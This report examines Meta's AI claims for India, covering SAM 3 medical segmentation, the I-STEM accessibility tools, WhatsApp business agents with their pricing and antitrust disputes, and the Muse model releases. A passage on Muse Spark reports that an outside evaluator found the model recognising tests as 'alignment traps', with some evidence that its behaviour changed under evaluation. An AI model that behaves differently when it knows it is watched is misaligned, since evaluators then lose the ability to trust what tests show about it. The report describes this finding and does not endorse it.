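OncoSeg is one of several attempts to use SAM 3 in medicine, and SAM 3 seems to have been a sensible starting point. In *Comparing SAM 2 and SAM 3 for Zero-Shot Segmentation*, Chakrabarty and Soni (2026) tested both models on 16 public medical datasets without further training, using clicks, boxes and ready-made outlines but no text. With clicks, SAM 3 was consistently better, and it was less likely to mark too much on the slice where the user clicked. With boxes and outlines, the gap was smaller on some CT and MRI structures, and each model had different problems recognising where an organ ends. Chakrabarty and Soni recommend SAM 3 as the default for most medical tasks.

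SAM 3 has more trouble finding a tumour from a text prompt than from a click, because it must link the word to an appearance, and it learned such links mostly from photographs. *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* (2026) says that researchers had not yet thoroughly explored how SAM 3's concept prompts work on tumours in different parts of the body.

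Two similarly named projects address this by retraining SAM 3 on medical images paired with text. *MedSAM3* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the component that detects objects and leaves the image and text encoders unchanged. In *Medical SAM3*, Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the whole model on 33 datasets covering ten types of imaging, because they considered photographs and scans too different for SAM 3 to work well on scans directly. OncoSeg's LoRA approach takes much less computation than full fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have compared the three on the same patients, so it isn't clear how much accuracy LoRA gives up.

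A general model also has to compete with specialised ones. *The Cost of Consistency*, a study of the gap between MedSAM-3 and nnU-Net, used SAM 3's image encoder with LoRA, much as OncoSeg does, and this setup ran out of memory on graphics cards with 16 gigabytes. The study advises laboratories with limited resources to use simpler, lighter networks, which give better results for the computing power they use. This is probably good advice for an Indian hospital that wants to outline one organ on one type of scanner. A single model for many organs and scanners is more attractive where nobody has the time or data to train separate ones.

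*Segment Any Tumour* (2025) presents another alternative, SAT3D, a model built specifically for tumours. Its developers trained it on 17,075 three-dimensional scans with matching outlines. It accounts for its own uncertainty, which could help a doctor decide which outlines to check first, and it works inside 3D Slicer, another free medical viewer. OncoSeg's developers say they plan to develop both an uncertainty measure and a 3D Slicer add-on.

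Some of OncoSeg's low scores would be low for any current system. *SAMRI-3D* (2026) tested several models on MRI scans and found that all of them did badly on a scattered brain tumour and on thin cartilage. The leading model, an adaptation of the older SAM 2, still averaged 0.79 on eight datasets it wasn't trained on. These tests used different images and targets from OncoSeg's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the choice of base model matters less than how a team adapts it.

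### AgriPoint and leaves

Wang cited AgriPoint as an example of segmenting leaves, but he didn't say whether it is a company, research group or app, which crops it covers, or how many farmers use it. Apart from coverage of the speech, there seems to be no public description of its work with SAM 3 and no test results.

Even the name AgriPoint is slightly uncertain. It appears in both Digital Watch's and The Singju Post's transcripts, but both also got AIKosh's name wrong, so they could share another mistake. AgriPoint may well have built something useful, since a small Indian developer could easily have a working product and no English-language paper about it. But Meta chose it as an example for an international audience, and a link to a demonstration or a trial would have let readers check the claim.

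The idea itself is plausible. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) uses "segment all ripe apples" as an example of a SAM 3 prompt, and a grower could ask for every leaf or brown spot. SAM 3's training data included iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, so a phone photo of a leaf is much closer to its training data than a CT scan of a pancreas is.

Outlining a leaf is only the first step towards assessing its health. If a leaf covers 10,000 pixels and its brown spots cover 1,500, then 15% of it shows damage, and a farmer could track that figure from week to week. But similar spots can come from a fungus, an insect or a lack of nutrients, and each needs a different treatment, so a second model or an agronomist would have to identify the cause.

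Results from similar projects are mixed. *Effective Segmentation of Grape Leaves Using Segment Anything Model 2* (Vashisht, Tekade and colleagues, 2025) used SAM 3's predecessor to mark signs of stress on grape leaves photographed in the field, and reported an accuracy of nearly 70%. Field photographs are hard to segment because leaves overlap, move in the wind and cast shadows. A large general model may not be necessary. *A User-Friendly Machine Learning Pipeline for Automated Leaf Segmentation* describes a smaller network that reached a Dice score of 0.781 on the leaves of a shrub after fine-tuning on 176 plant images, which one person could probably label in a few days.

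## Tools for people with disabilities

I-STEM has the longest record of any project Wang named. Its founders were converting textbooks for blind students years before Meta funded them, and its mobile app has just over 31,000 users. Meta helped pay for the newer career tools Wang described, although he didn't mention this. There seems to be no public statement of which Meta model, if any, the tools run on. His figure of more than 20 million excluded people roughly matches the size of some groups of disabled Indians, but nobody has measured the group he described.

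### Checking the 20 million

Wang said more than 20 million disabled Indians were "locked out" of schooling, work and online services, and he blamed the design of the digital world. India's 2011 census, the last one completed, counted 26.8 million people with disabilities, or 2.2% of the population, including about 5 million with a seeing disability and about 5 million with a hearing disability. If Wang's number is right, roughly three in four disabled Indians are locked out. Digital Watch summarized the speech as if 20 million were the total number of disabled people.

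The nearest official statistic concerns work. The/Nudge Institute's *Pragati AI for Impact* (2025), a brochure from an Indian anti-poverty organisation, cites a 2018 government survey in which 23.8% of people with disabilities took part in the workforce. Applied to the census total, that leaves

26.8 million × (1 − 0.238) ≈ 20.4 million

people outside it. This may be where "more than 20 million" comes from, though that is a guess. If so, the figure includes schoolchildren and retired people, who aren't locked out of jobs in any useful sense.

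A similar figure appears in *NClude*, an MIT Solve competition entry for a career tool linked to I-STEM. According to the entry, over 20 million working-age Indians with disabilities are unemployed because of digital and AI-driven barriers. That is hard to reconcile with the census, because 20 million would be three-quarters of all the disabled people counted, of any age.

The cause is also doubtful. The/Nudge Institute's brochure also reports that 57% of disabled Indians lose their jobs after the disability begins and that only 1.4% receive vocational training. Someone who loses their sight at 40 may struggle with a recruitment website, but their employer may also be unwilling to adapt the job. A blind person with a good job may be unable to use a banking app. Education, work and digital services don't always exclude the same people, and a single number can't show how much the groups overlap.

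The real number could also be higher than Wang's. Sawhney (2020), in *I-Stem*, used a worldwide estimate of 1.3 billion people with disabilities, or about one person in six. India's census figure of 2.2% is so far below this that the census probably missed a great many people. It used eight broad categories of disability, while a 2016 Indian law recognises 21 conditions.

### I-STEM before Meta

Kartik Sawhney, one of I-STEM's founders, is blind. In 2011 he asked India's central school board for permission to study science in his last two years of school. The board refused, saying blind students couldn't manage such a visual subject. After nine months of petitions, it changed the rule for all blind students. Engineering colleges then denied him the support he needed to sit their entrance exam, so he took a computer science degree at Stanford instead. Sawhney gives this account in MIT Solve's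 *I-Stem*.

I-STEM stands for Inclusive Science, Technology, Engineering and Mathematics. According to Microsoft's *Increasing access to education for people with disabilities*, it began as a self-advocacy group for blind and low-vision people interested in those subjects. *I-STEM*, a profile by iTIC, a start-up incubator at IIT Hyderabad, dates the organisation to October 2019 and lists three other co-founders: Akashdeep Bansal, Shakul Raj Sonker and Sunil Choudhary.

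I-STEM's early products converted documents for people who can't read print and captioned audio and video for people who are deaf or hard of hearing. It also ran mentoring and put disabled jobseekers in touch with employers. Microsoft gave I-STEM a grant. I-STEM's software used Microsoft's Azure service to recognise text, then used its own models to work out the page layout.

Most of the published numbers come from I-STEM itself. An early profile, UNICEF's *I-Stem*, gave nearly 500 users. In his MIT Solve entry, Sawhney wrote that I-STEM had worked with over 2,000 people and converted over 10,000 pages, and aimed to reach 50,000 people and a million pages by 2022. GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, paid for a phone app from July 2021 and later for a voice service in local languages. GSMA's *I-Stem* reports just over 31,000 app users, nearly 9,000 of them women, but doesn't specify how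 many use the app regularly. Even so, 31,000 is a lot for a specialised service from a team of at most 50, though it is a little over one in a thousand of the disabled people counted in the census.

### What Meta paid for

I-STEM received a grant from Meta and The/Nudge Institute in February 2025, according to GSMA. The money came through Pragati, which The/Nudge Institute runs and describes as a corporate social responsibility initiative of Meta. I-STEM was one of nine non-profits in the group, according to *Pragati AI for Impact Convening by Meta and The Nudge Institute* (2025), a press release published by The Week. The brochure lists an innovation grant of 10 million rupees, then about $115,000, while the programme's website gives a range of 4 to 15 million rupees per organisation. Neither gives the exact amount I-STEM received.

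The grant was for adding a career coach, a tutor and an agent to I-STEM's existing software. The agent completes tasks on websites and apps that disabled people otherwise can't use. The/Nudge Institute's *Pragati* set a short timetable, asking grantees to finish development by the end of April 2025, run a pilot by the end of June and start full deployment in mid-July.

Wang mentioned converting textbooks and giving career guidance in the same sentence, combining a service that predates Meta's funding with one that Meta had helped pay for. He fairly credited both to "world-class developers" in India, but a listener would probably have assumed that both ran on Meta's AI.

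I-STEM's tools may use Meta's models. *AI for Economic and Social Good in India* (Carter and Hermansen, 2026), a Linux Foundation study that Meta commissioned, reports that Pragati exists to support open-source AI and that another grantee, Adalat AI, fine-tuned Meta's Llama language model to transcribe court hearings. But the published descriptions of I-STEM's tools mention only "vision foundational models" and "a large language model", without naming a maker. I-STEM is therefore good evidence that Meta funds useful work in India, but much weaker evidence of what Meta's models can do.

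### Turning a textbook page into speech

Suppose a blind student has a photograph of a physics textbook page with two columns of text, a table, a formula and a circuit diagram. A screen reader, the program that reads a computer's or phone's screen aloud, detects no text in the photograph.

The software first finds the letters in the image and turns them into characters, a step called text recognition. UNICEF's profile of I-STEM gives an average accuracy of 91.74% for text and 90.84% for text in tables, but doesn't define either figure. If the first is the percentage of characters recognized correctly, a page of 2,000 characters would contain about 165 mistakes. Text recognition has improved a great deal since these results, but they show why I-STEM didn't rely on software alone.

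The software must then work out the page's reading order. If it reads straight across two columns, it joins half a sentence about voltage to half a sentence about magnets. It also has to mark headings, so the student can jump between them, and connect each number in a table to its row and column. Without those links, the student hears "4.2, 6.1, 3.8" and can't tell which material each number belongs to. Sawhney wrote that earlier tools extracted plain text and dropped this structure, which was fine for business cards but not for textbooks.

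UNICEF also reports an F1 score of 0.87, presumably for finding such parts of the page. F1 has the same formula as the Dice score for tumour outlines but counts items instead of pixels. For example, if a book has 100 headings and the software marks 100 items as headings, 87 of them correctly, it scores 0.87. The student would miss 13 headings and hear 13 false ones.

Formulas are harder to read aloud than ordinary text because their meaning depends on the position of the symbols. For example, "a plus b over c" could mean (a + b)/c or a + b/c. I-STEM built a tool for this with Samarthanam Trust, an Indian disability charity. According to the trust's *Content Accessibility for the Blind*, a language model rewrites the notation in words, the way Indian teachers speak mathematics, and a speech generator reads them aloud.

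A companion tool describes diagrams. The user uploads the page, and a vision model, given instructions about the scientific context, returns a written description almost at once. Samarthanam Trust reports that accuracy varies with the quality and complexity of the image, and says mechanics and electronics are difficult subjects. Both tools work mainly in English, which limits their use in schools that teach in Hindi or Tamil.

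The student can listen to the result or, if the document is properly structured, read it on a braille display, a strip of small pins that rise to form characters. Braille suits formulas because a reader can go back over a bracket with a finger, which is harder to do with speech. But mathematics has its own braille codes, so a program must convert the formula again. The Samarthanam project produced only audio.

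A mistake at any of these steps can do harm, and the worst mistakes are the ones that sound right. For example, two 6-ohm resistors in parallel have a combined resistance of 3 ohms. If the description of the diagram puts them in series, a student who reasons correctly will still calculate 12 ohms and lose the mark. Older software often turned a misread formula into gibberish, so the listener could tell something was wrong. A language model is more likely to produce a plausible but wrong formula, and a blind student can't check it by looking at the page.

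This makes human checking essential for technical material. Sawhney wrote in 2020 that people at I-STEM corrected the software's errors, "guaranteeing 100% accuracy", but this was a promise rather than a test result, and people also make mistakes. He argued that working entirely by hand took far too long and that full automation wasn't accurate enough, particularly for technical content. According to UNICEF's profile, I-STEM's approach could save institutions up to 70% of the cost of manual conversion. Human checking is also the hardest part to expand, and GSMA doesn't report how much of the material the app's 31,000 users receive has been checked by a person.

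### Career guidance by voice

The career tool appears to be NClude. MIT Solve's entry for it lists the same three parts as I-STEM's grant, and *Nclude*, a listing by the Indian development management school ISDM, credits it to Sawhney. People can use it on the web, through WhatsApp or through an automated phone line, which matters for those without a smartphone or much schooling.

A caller might say that she has low vision, has finished school and likes working with numbers. The system turns her speech into text, and a language model compares her interests and needs with job categories, labour-market data and the experiences of disabled professionals. The system then suggests careers aloud. The tutor can teach her skills she lacks, and the task agent can fill in an application on a website that doesn't work with her screen reader.

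Speech recognition is a weak point, since accuracy on Indian phone calls varies widely by language. NClude's makers haven't published an accuracy figure or a list of languages, and ISDM describes adding languages as a future plan. The coach may also give bad advice. A model whose training data mostly shows blind people in a few occupations may keep suggesting those, and the caller won't know which others it left out. According to the entry, the coach draws on disabled professionals' experience, which should help if the examples are varied enough.

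The task agent can do more direct damage. If it enters the wrong date of birth or disability category on a government form, the applicant may lose a benefit or a job and may not find out why. It should read every entry back and wait for the applicant to confirm before submitting. Many people would otherwise have a relative fill in the form, but relatives also make mistakes, and the applicant loses privacy.

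By the makers' count, users have submitted over 10,000 job applications and found about 600 jobs, earning over $150,000 in total. That is roughly one job for every 17 applications and $250 in earnings per job. The entry doesn't give the period, so the earnings could be a few weeks' pay or the total from short contracts. It also doesn't show how many of these people would have found work anyway. ISDM puts the number of users at over 2,000. The/Nudge Institute had projected in its brochure that the career module would reach 100,000 users in 2026 through 80 non-profit organisations.

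### Meta's glasses as an aid for blind people

Meta's Ray-Ban glasses are the one product it sells in India that can help blind people directly. They contain a camera, microphones and small speakers, and a wearer can ask the assistant what is in front of them or have it read a sign. Williams (2025), in *How We're Advancing Accessibility at Meta*, announced an option for more detailed answers and "Call a Volunteer", which connects a blind wearer to a sighted person. Volunteers come through Be My Eyes, an established service that also has a free phone app.

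The glasses went on sale in India in May 2025 from 29,900 rupees, about $350, which is more than the average earnings per job that NClude reports. Meta added Hindi to the assistant that October. A phone can already describe a photograph or call a volunteer, so the main advantage of the glasses is that they leave both hands free, which helps a lot when someone is holding a cane in one hand and a shopping bag in the other.

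The Indian government promotes the glasses in a case study, IndiaAI's *Meta AI Glasses*. The case study describes a pilot in which wearers scan a QR code and make small payments by voice. This could spare blind shoppers from handing their phone to a stranger, as long as the glasses read out the payee and the amount first. But the case study has no results from Indian users. Its example of the glasses in regular use comes from American rehabilitation centres for blind military veterans, where staff train people to use them.

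Training seems to matter. In July 2026 Meta funded hands-on workshops for blind and low-vision users at the Braille Institute of America, according to its *AI Glasses Impact Grant Recipients* (2026). Business Today's *Gujarat govt taps Meta for AI-led governance push* (2026) reports that Meta planned to try its AI glasses with visually impaired people in Gujarat. A useful trial there would record how many people still wore the glasses after a few months, and how often the glasses correctly read a medicine packet or a bus sign in Gujarati script, because a wrong dose or bus number can do more harm than a wrong description of a landscape.

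Meta's glasses also need an internet connection to describe a scene. The government's IndiaAI casebook, *AI for accessibility*, includes several alternatives, including NeuroDrishti, AI glasses for people with visual impairments, and PathPal, a mobility aid that works offline.

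## WhatsApp business agents, from trial to paid service

Wang told the summit in February 2026 that small Indian businesses were using WhatsApp agents. Meta had not yet launched them in India, so he was probably describing a trial. Meta launched the agents there in May, though some businesses were still on a waitlist in July. Indian news sites reported that the agent was free, which seems to have been true of the version in the small-business app. Since August, larger firms have paid Meta about 4 to 5 US cents for each message the agent sends. Meta has also barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, including in India, except where the law requires it to allow them.

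### How an agent answers a customer

Many small Indian shops answer customers' questions about prices, stock and delivery through WhatsApp Business, a separate app with a profile, opening hours and a product catalogue. IBTimes India's *WhatsApp announces AI upgrade for round-the-clock SME customer support in India* (2026) cites a study, publicised by WhatsApp, in which 91% of India's online adults chatted with a business every week. The figure excludes people who are offline and doesn't measure use of AI, but it suggests that shops have many messages to answer.

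The agent takes over some of that work. Ghosh (2026) writes in *Whatsapp Launches Free AI Agent For Businesses* that it draws on the shop's website, catalogue, profile and opening hours, and that the owner can add documents, images and sample replies. Suppose a customer writes to a sari shop at 11 p.m. to ask whether it has a blue cotton sari and delivers to Nashik. The model gets the question and the shop's information, finds the sari in the catalogue and the delivery rule in a document, and writes a reply. If the customer then wants a discount on ten saris, the agent can alert the owner, who can take over the chat. The owner can also pause the agent, set the hours when it responds or turn it off for particular customers.

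The model probably reads the shop's files afresh for each reply. Ghosh calls uploading them a way to "train" the AI, but it probably doesn't change the model's weights. A typical message uses 20,000 to 25,000 tokens, according to Meta (2026), while a sentence about opening hours needs perhaps 20. Most of the rest is presumably Meta's instructions, the shop's information and the earlier conversation, though some could be intermediate reasoning that the customer never sees.

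Wang's figure of ten minutes to create an agent is plausible for a shop that already has its hours and catalogue in the app, because the owner mainly has to switch the agent on and add a few sample replies. Ten minutes wouldn't be enough to photograph 300 saris, correct last year's prices and test the agent with awkward questions, and in many shops these tasks will be most of the work.

### What was available in India, and when

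WhatsApp announced the Indian launch of the feature, then called Business AI, on 7 May, 11 weeks after Wang's speech. IBTimes India reported that it would reach "eligible" businesses over the coming weeks.

Meta's business agent was most likely still in a pilot in India in February. Particle News, a site that summarises other outlets' reporting, lists India, Mexico and Brazil as the countries where Meta ran pilots before the agent's global launch. It isn't clear when the Indian pilot began, how many firms were in it or how Meta chose them. If Wang meant the pilot, he was right that some Indian businesses had agents, but others that wanted one at the time might well have been unable to get it.

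Meta announced the global launch on 3 June at an event in London (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta offers new AI messaging options for businesses*). The product, now called Meta Business Agent, worked in Instagram messages and Messenger as well as WhatsApp (Hale, 2026, *Meta's AI Business Agent is a small and medium businesses guru*).

On 8 July, India TV News' *WhatsApp launches Meta Business Agent in India* (2026) reported a second launch in India, along with new features for finding businesses inside WhatsApp. Ghosh wrote two days later, nearly five months after the speech, that only selected businesses had immediate access and that others could join a waitlist. The July product looks like a renamed and extended version of the one from May, since it does nearly the same job in the same app.

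### Why some reports call it free

Meta Business Agent comes in two versions. One is part of the WhatsApp Business app, which a business owner runs on a phone. The other is for firms that connect their own computer systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business Platform.

The app version can't take payments, pass a chat to a particular member of staff or message many customers at once, according to Wati, which sells software for the platform and so has an interest in pointing out the app's limits. WhatsApp had said in May that payments through UPI, India's instant bank-transfer system, would start soon. Wati's description isn't specific to India, so it doesn't show whether UPI payments started. Particle News reports that the platform version can connect to outside systems such as Shopify, for online shops, and Zendesk, for customer support.

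Meta launched the platform version on 1 July and began charging for it on 1 August, according to 360dialog's *Meta Business Agent complete guide for WhatsApp API users*. Both versions therefore seem to have been free in July, when Indian news sites reported that the agent cost nothing.

Those reports are a poor guide to what small firms will pay later. Particle News reported that Meta planned token charges for large customers and subscriptions for smaller ones, through a plan called Meta One. Hutchinson also described global access through paid subscriptions. It isn't clear whether Indian shops could still use the app version for free in December.

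Meta charges the same rate worldwide for the agent on the platform, $2 per million tokens, although its other WhatsApp charges vary by country. The rate covers both AI processing and message delivery. Meta bills Indian firms in rupees at the day's exchange rate. The uniform rate is a heavier burden where wages are lower, because automation saves less money there.

Paying was also difficult at first. From 1 August, Meta delivered an agent's messages only if the business had a payment method, and the only method available was a credit line that Meta had to approve. Meta began accepting cards on 8 September, but only Visa and Mastercard. A business whose only card is from RuPay, India's domestic network, can't pay by card.

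### A monthly bill

The cost of a month's conversations is

cost = conversations × tokens per conversation × $2 / 1,000,000

In one of Meta's two examples, the agent uses four messages and about 80,000 tokens to answer a simple enquiry, such as when a shop opens. In the other, it uses ten messages and about 250,000 tokens to help a customer who is stuck assembling a product.

Suppose a furniture shop on the platform has 20 conversations a day, of which 16 are simple and four are complex. Over a 30-day month, it would pay:

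| Type | Conversations | Agent's messages | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 480 | 1,920 | 38.4 million | $76.80 |
| Complex | 120 | 1,200 | 30 million | $60.00 |
| Total | 600 | 3,120 | 68.4 million | $136.80 |

At 90 rupees to the dollar, the total is about 12,300 rupees. Complex conversations make up a fifth of all conversations but 44% of the bill. The agent could be good value for a firm that would otherwise pay someone to answer messages at night, but poor value for an owner who has time to answer them between customers. The shop has limited control over the bill because Meta's design of the agent largely determines how much text the model reads before each reply.

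Since 1 October, Meta has also charged platform customers for replies written by staff or by another company's AI, which had been free since November 2024. Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* mentions a free monthly allowance, which charles, a company that sells WhatsApp software, says is 1,000 messages per phone number. At the delivery rate Meta's comparison uses for Brazil, 0.68 cents per message, the shop's 3,120 staff-written replies would cost about $14 after that allowance, plus wages.

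Meta estimates that 1,000 AI replies to customers in Brazil cost about $27 with a simple model from another company, $97 with a more advanced one, and $40 to $50 with its own agent. So Meta's agent is cheaper only for a firm that needs the advanced model. Many shops probably don't, since a simple model can answer questions about opening hours. The estimates of competitors' prices also come from Meta, which is selling its own agent.

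### Evidence of use, and the advertising connection

The pilots in India, Mexico and Brazil had produced an installed base of more than one million businesses by the global launch, according to Particle News. The figure presumably comes from Meta. "Installed" suggests that each business had set up an agent, but the figure doesn't show how much customers used the agents or how many of the businesses were in each country. Still, a million is a lot for a trial, and it makes Wang's claim that Indian firms were already using agents easier to believe.

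There is much less evidence that agents help the businesses. Ghosh suggests they could cut costs and improve contact with customers, but that is a prediction. Meta could test it fairly easily by giving access to a random half of the shops on the waitlist and comparing their sales and complaints with those of the shops still waiting.

Agents also complement Meta's main business, advertising. Generative tools like those Wang mentioned can produce several versions of a caption or product picture, which helps a shop that can't afford a designer. Wang said these tools make advertising more efficient, which is true only if each extra sale costs less than it would with ordinary advertisements.

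A shop can buy an advertisement that opens a WhatsApp chat when tapped, and let the agent answer the customer's questions. For a limited time after the tap, Meta delivers the shop's other messages for free, but it still charges platform customers for the agent's tokens, on top of the price of the advertisement.

### Wrong answers and languages

An agent can give a wrong answer because the shop's information is wrong. If the owner raises a price in the shop but forgets to update the catalogue, the agent will quote the old price until someone corrects it. Because the agent runs on a language model, it can also make up a plausible answer when information is missing, such as a returns policy that the shop doesn't have.

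Ghosh writes that documents and sample replies help the agent answer more accurately, but doesn't say how accurate it is. If the error rate were only 2%, a hypothetical figure, about 62 of the furniture shop's 3,120 messages a month would give customers a wrong answer. The shop would have to honour the mistakes or argue with the customers.

Human takeover helps most when the agent detects that it can't handle a request, and much less when it confidently gives a wrong answer, because then nothing prompts the owner to check. Testing the agent beforehand is a better safeguard against such errors. On the platform, a firm can restrict its agent to a list of chosen people before opening it to everyone, and Meta doesn't require a payment method for this. An owner could add a few frank relatives to the list and ask them to test the agent by haggling with it.

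WhatsApp says the agent can handle conversations in all of India's native languages, according to IBTimes India. That is a much broader claim than Meta makes for its other products, such as Reels dubbing, which covers six Indian languages. Typed messages are easier to handle than dubbing because they require no speech recognition or voice generation, and large language models can do a reasonable job in Hindi or Tamil. But many Indian languages have little written text to learn from, so the claim to cover all of them is hard to believe without test results. If the agent accepts voice messages, the problems with speech recognition would also return.

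The bill may also depend on the language. Many language models break text in Indian scripts into more tokens than English text with the same meaning, so a catalogue in Tamil could cost more to process than the same catalogue in English. Meta doesn't break down its estimates of tokens per message by language.

### Privacy when Meta's AI reads the chat

WhatsApp encrypts personal chats end to end, so its servers can't read the messages. A business agent can't work that way, because Meta's model has to process a question to answer it. A customer who asks a pharmacy's agent about a medicine therefore shares the question with Meta's systems as well as the pharmacist.

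This doesn't expose the customer's chats with friends or mean that Meta's employees read the question. The more important questions are how long Meta keeps the text and whether it uses the text to train models or choose advertisements. The shop decides to switch on the agent, but the customer may reveal an illness or a debt, so the customer needs to know about the agent before typing.

India's courts are already dealing with a related dispute over the data WhatsApp shares. According to the law firm Fox Mandal, an appeals tribunal clarified in December 2025 that its requirements on transparency and user choice cover all sharing for non-WhatsApp purposes, including advertising. On 23 February 2026, four days after Wang's speech, Meta and WhatsApp undertook to comply by 16 March. Their challenge to a penalty was then still before the Supreme Court, where the Competition Commission of India was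 also seeking to restore a five-year ban on data sharing.

It isn't obvious how these requirements apply to agents. Answering a customer's question about a medicine is arguably a WhatsApp purpose, but using that question to choose which ads the customer sees on Instagram would not be.

### Other countries of the Global South

India, Mexico and Brazil got the agent early because Meta ran its pilots there, and the June launch was global. The service still suits businesses in some countries better than in others. Meta offers platform accounts in 16 currencies, including those of India, Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Peru, Indonesia and Malaysia, but none from Africa. A firm in Lagos or Nairobi can pay in dollars, but its costs in local currency will rise whenever that currency falls against the dollar.

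### Rival AI assistants on WhatsApp

In October 2025 Meta introduced terms that bar outside companies from WhatsApp's business platform when AI is the main service they offer. Businesses can still use AI for customer support, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted. A Mumbai bakery can therefore use another company's model to answer questions about cakes, but that company can't offer its own general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, is still available there.

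Two affected companies, Luzia and Zapia, complained in Brazil in November 2025. The competition authority, CADE, ordered Meta in January to suspend the terms while it investigated. A federal court blocked the order later that month (Baumert, 2026, *Meta wins ruling to lift CADE's block on WhatsApp's AI chatbot terms*), but CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld it on 4 March. Meta had argued that chatbots could overload its systems and that their developers didn't need WhatsApp to compete, but the tribunal considered a total ban disproportionate.

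Meta then told CADE that it would admit the rivals but charge them 6.25 US cents per message from 11 March, according to Digital Policy Alert. That is about nine times the 0.68 cents in Meta's Brazilian price comparison, and more than a business pays for a typical message from Meta's own agent, including AI processing. A rival offering a free chatbot would owe Meta $18.75 a month for each user who received ten replies a day.

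CADE reported that in April the tribunal ruled that the charge breached its order and upheld a fine of 250,000 reais a day until Meta complied. Meta replied that the order didn't forbid charging and that its fee was reasonable and in line with those of other platforms. By the end of the month, Meta had told CADE that a federal court in São Paulo had suspended the fine and ordered the two sides into conciliation talks, according to MLex's *Meta says São Paulo court has suspended daily fine over WhatsApp, AI* (2026). In October Meta still listed Brazil as a country where it charges rivals.

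The European case was similar. Meta readmitted rival assistants for a fee in March, but European regulators considered the fee equivalent in practice to the earlier ban. On 9 June they ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days and maintain it until the investigation ends, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order rests on a provisional finding that Meta abused a dominant position, and breaking it could cost Meta up to 10% of its annual turnover. Meta says it had already stopped charging on 13 May.

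A Meta spokesperson called the order regulatory overreach that would let some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. Meta's law firm, Slaughter and May, has announced that Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August. The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

Meta's objection is reasonable when the rival is a company like Google, which can afford to pay for its messages. It is weaker against smaller companies such as Luzia or Zapia, because the same fee could make it impossible for them to run a free assistant. The worry about overloaded systems is a better argument for limiting traffic than for excluding one type of company.

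Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) lists the places where the law requires Meta to allow rival assistants on WhatsApp: the 30 countries of the European Economic Area, Brazil and, since 15 October, Türkiye. Meta charges AI providers only in Brazil. India isn't on the list, and there seems to be no Indian competition case about chatbots on WhatsApp. Indians can still use a rival assistant in its own app or a browser, but Meta's assistant has no general-purpose competitor on WhatsApp, where they already talk to their families and shops.

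## The models Meta released from April to November 2026

Meta kept to the timetable Wang gave in New Delhi. It released the first of the new models, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, seven weeks after the speech, and several more by mid-November. It presented none of them as a model for India or the Global South, and its announcements contain no test results in an Indian language. The most obviously useful one for India is Muse Voice Transcribe, a paid speech recogniser that supports five Indian languages. Meta also released the weights of a large general-purpose model, though few Indian universities own computers that could run it. The Muse agent, which comes closest to the personal superintelligence in Wang's speech, had a waitlist in India in November but no launch date.

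| Model | Released | Main use | Who can use it | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | General-purpose assistant | Meta AI users, selected developers | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Low-cost agents | Apparently developers | Closed |
| Muse Voice Transcribe | Early September | Live speech recognition | Developers, users of Meta's Mac app | Closed |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Long, complex tasks | Developers, with Muse subscribers to follow | Closed |
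| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Coding and long tasks | Anyone who can run or rent it, within the licence | Downloadable |
| Muse Ember | 9 November | Cheap, repetitive tasks | Developers | Closed |

### Muse Spark

Muse Spark is a reasoning model, meaning it works through intermediate steps before it answers. It handles text and pictures, uses outside tools and can divide a problem among several agents. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta called the model the first product of a "ground-up overhaul" and acknowledged that it was weaker at coding and at tasks with many steps.

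Much of the announcement is about efficiency. Meta can now reach the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the training computation. It also trained Muse Spark to keep its reasoning short, by rewarding correct answers and penalising long deliberation. In simplified form, the model learns to maximise

reward = correctness − λ × length of reasoning

where λ sets how much the length counts. On competition mathematics, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve the same problems in far fewer steps, and then lengthened its reasoning again to get better results. Meta gave the reason for this: it wants to serve billions of people, and every extra step costs money. That matters for India, where advertisers pay much less per user than in America, so a free assistant has to be cheap to run.

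A separate "Contemplating" mode runs several agents in parallel to apply more computation to hard questions. Muse Spark scored 58% in this mode on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts.

Muse Spark was available immediately on Meta's AI website and in the Meta AI app, and selected developers got a private preview. NewsX quoted Meta as promising to bring it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and the company's glasses "in the coming weeks". Meta doesn't seem to have announced a separate date for India. Most Indian users probably first used Muse Spark through WhatsApp, perhaps without knowing which model it was.

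Meta's examples resemble the health plan in Wang's speech. In one, a pescatarian with high cholesterol uploads a picture of food, and the model puts a green or red dot on each item and explains its advice. More than 1,000 physicians helped Meta prepare the health training data. Meta doesn't say in the announcement where they practise, and it names no languages. A fairer test for India would be a question in Tamil about a photograph of a thali, a platter of small dishes.

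Meta reported that Muse Spark reliably refuses dangerous requests about biological and chemical weapons, but again did not say which languages it tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had observed. It often identified scenarios as "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should therefore behave honestly. Meta found initial evidence that this awareness may change the model's behaviour in a small number of tests, none of them about hazardous capabilities, and decided that this was no reason to delay the release.

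Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described the closed weights as a pivot from Meta's earlier open-source strategy. Wang had not said in New Delhi that the new models would be open. On the day of the release, Zuckerberg wrote that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta released the first large one six months later.

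### Muse Spark 1.1

Meta then released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, apparently alongside the Meta Model API, which gives developers pay-per-use access to Meta's models. Fortune (2026) quoted Zuckerberg as saying the company was concentrating on strong models "at very low cost". Low prices would help developers in poorer countries more than slightly higher benchmark scores would.

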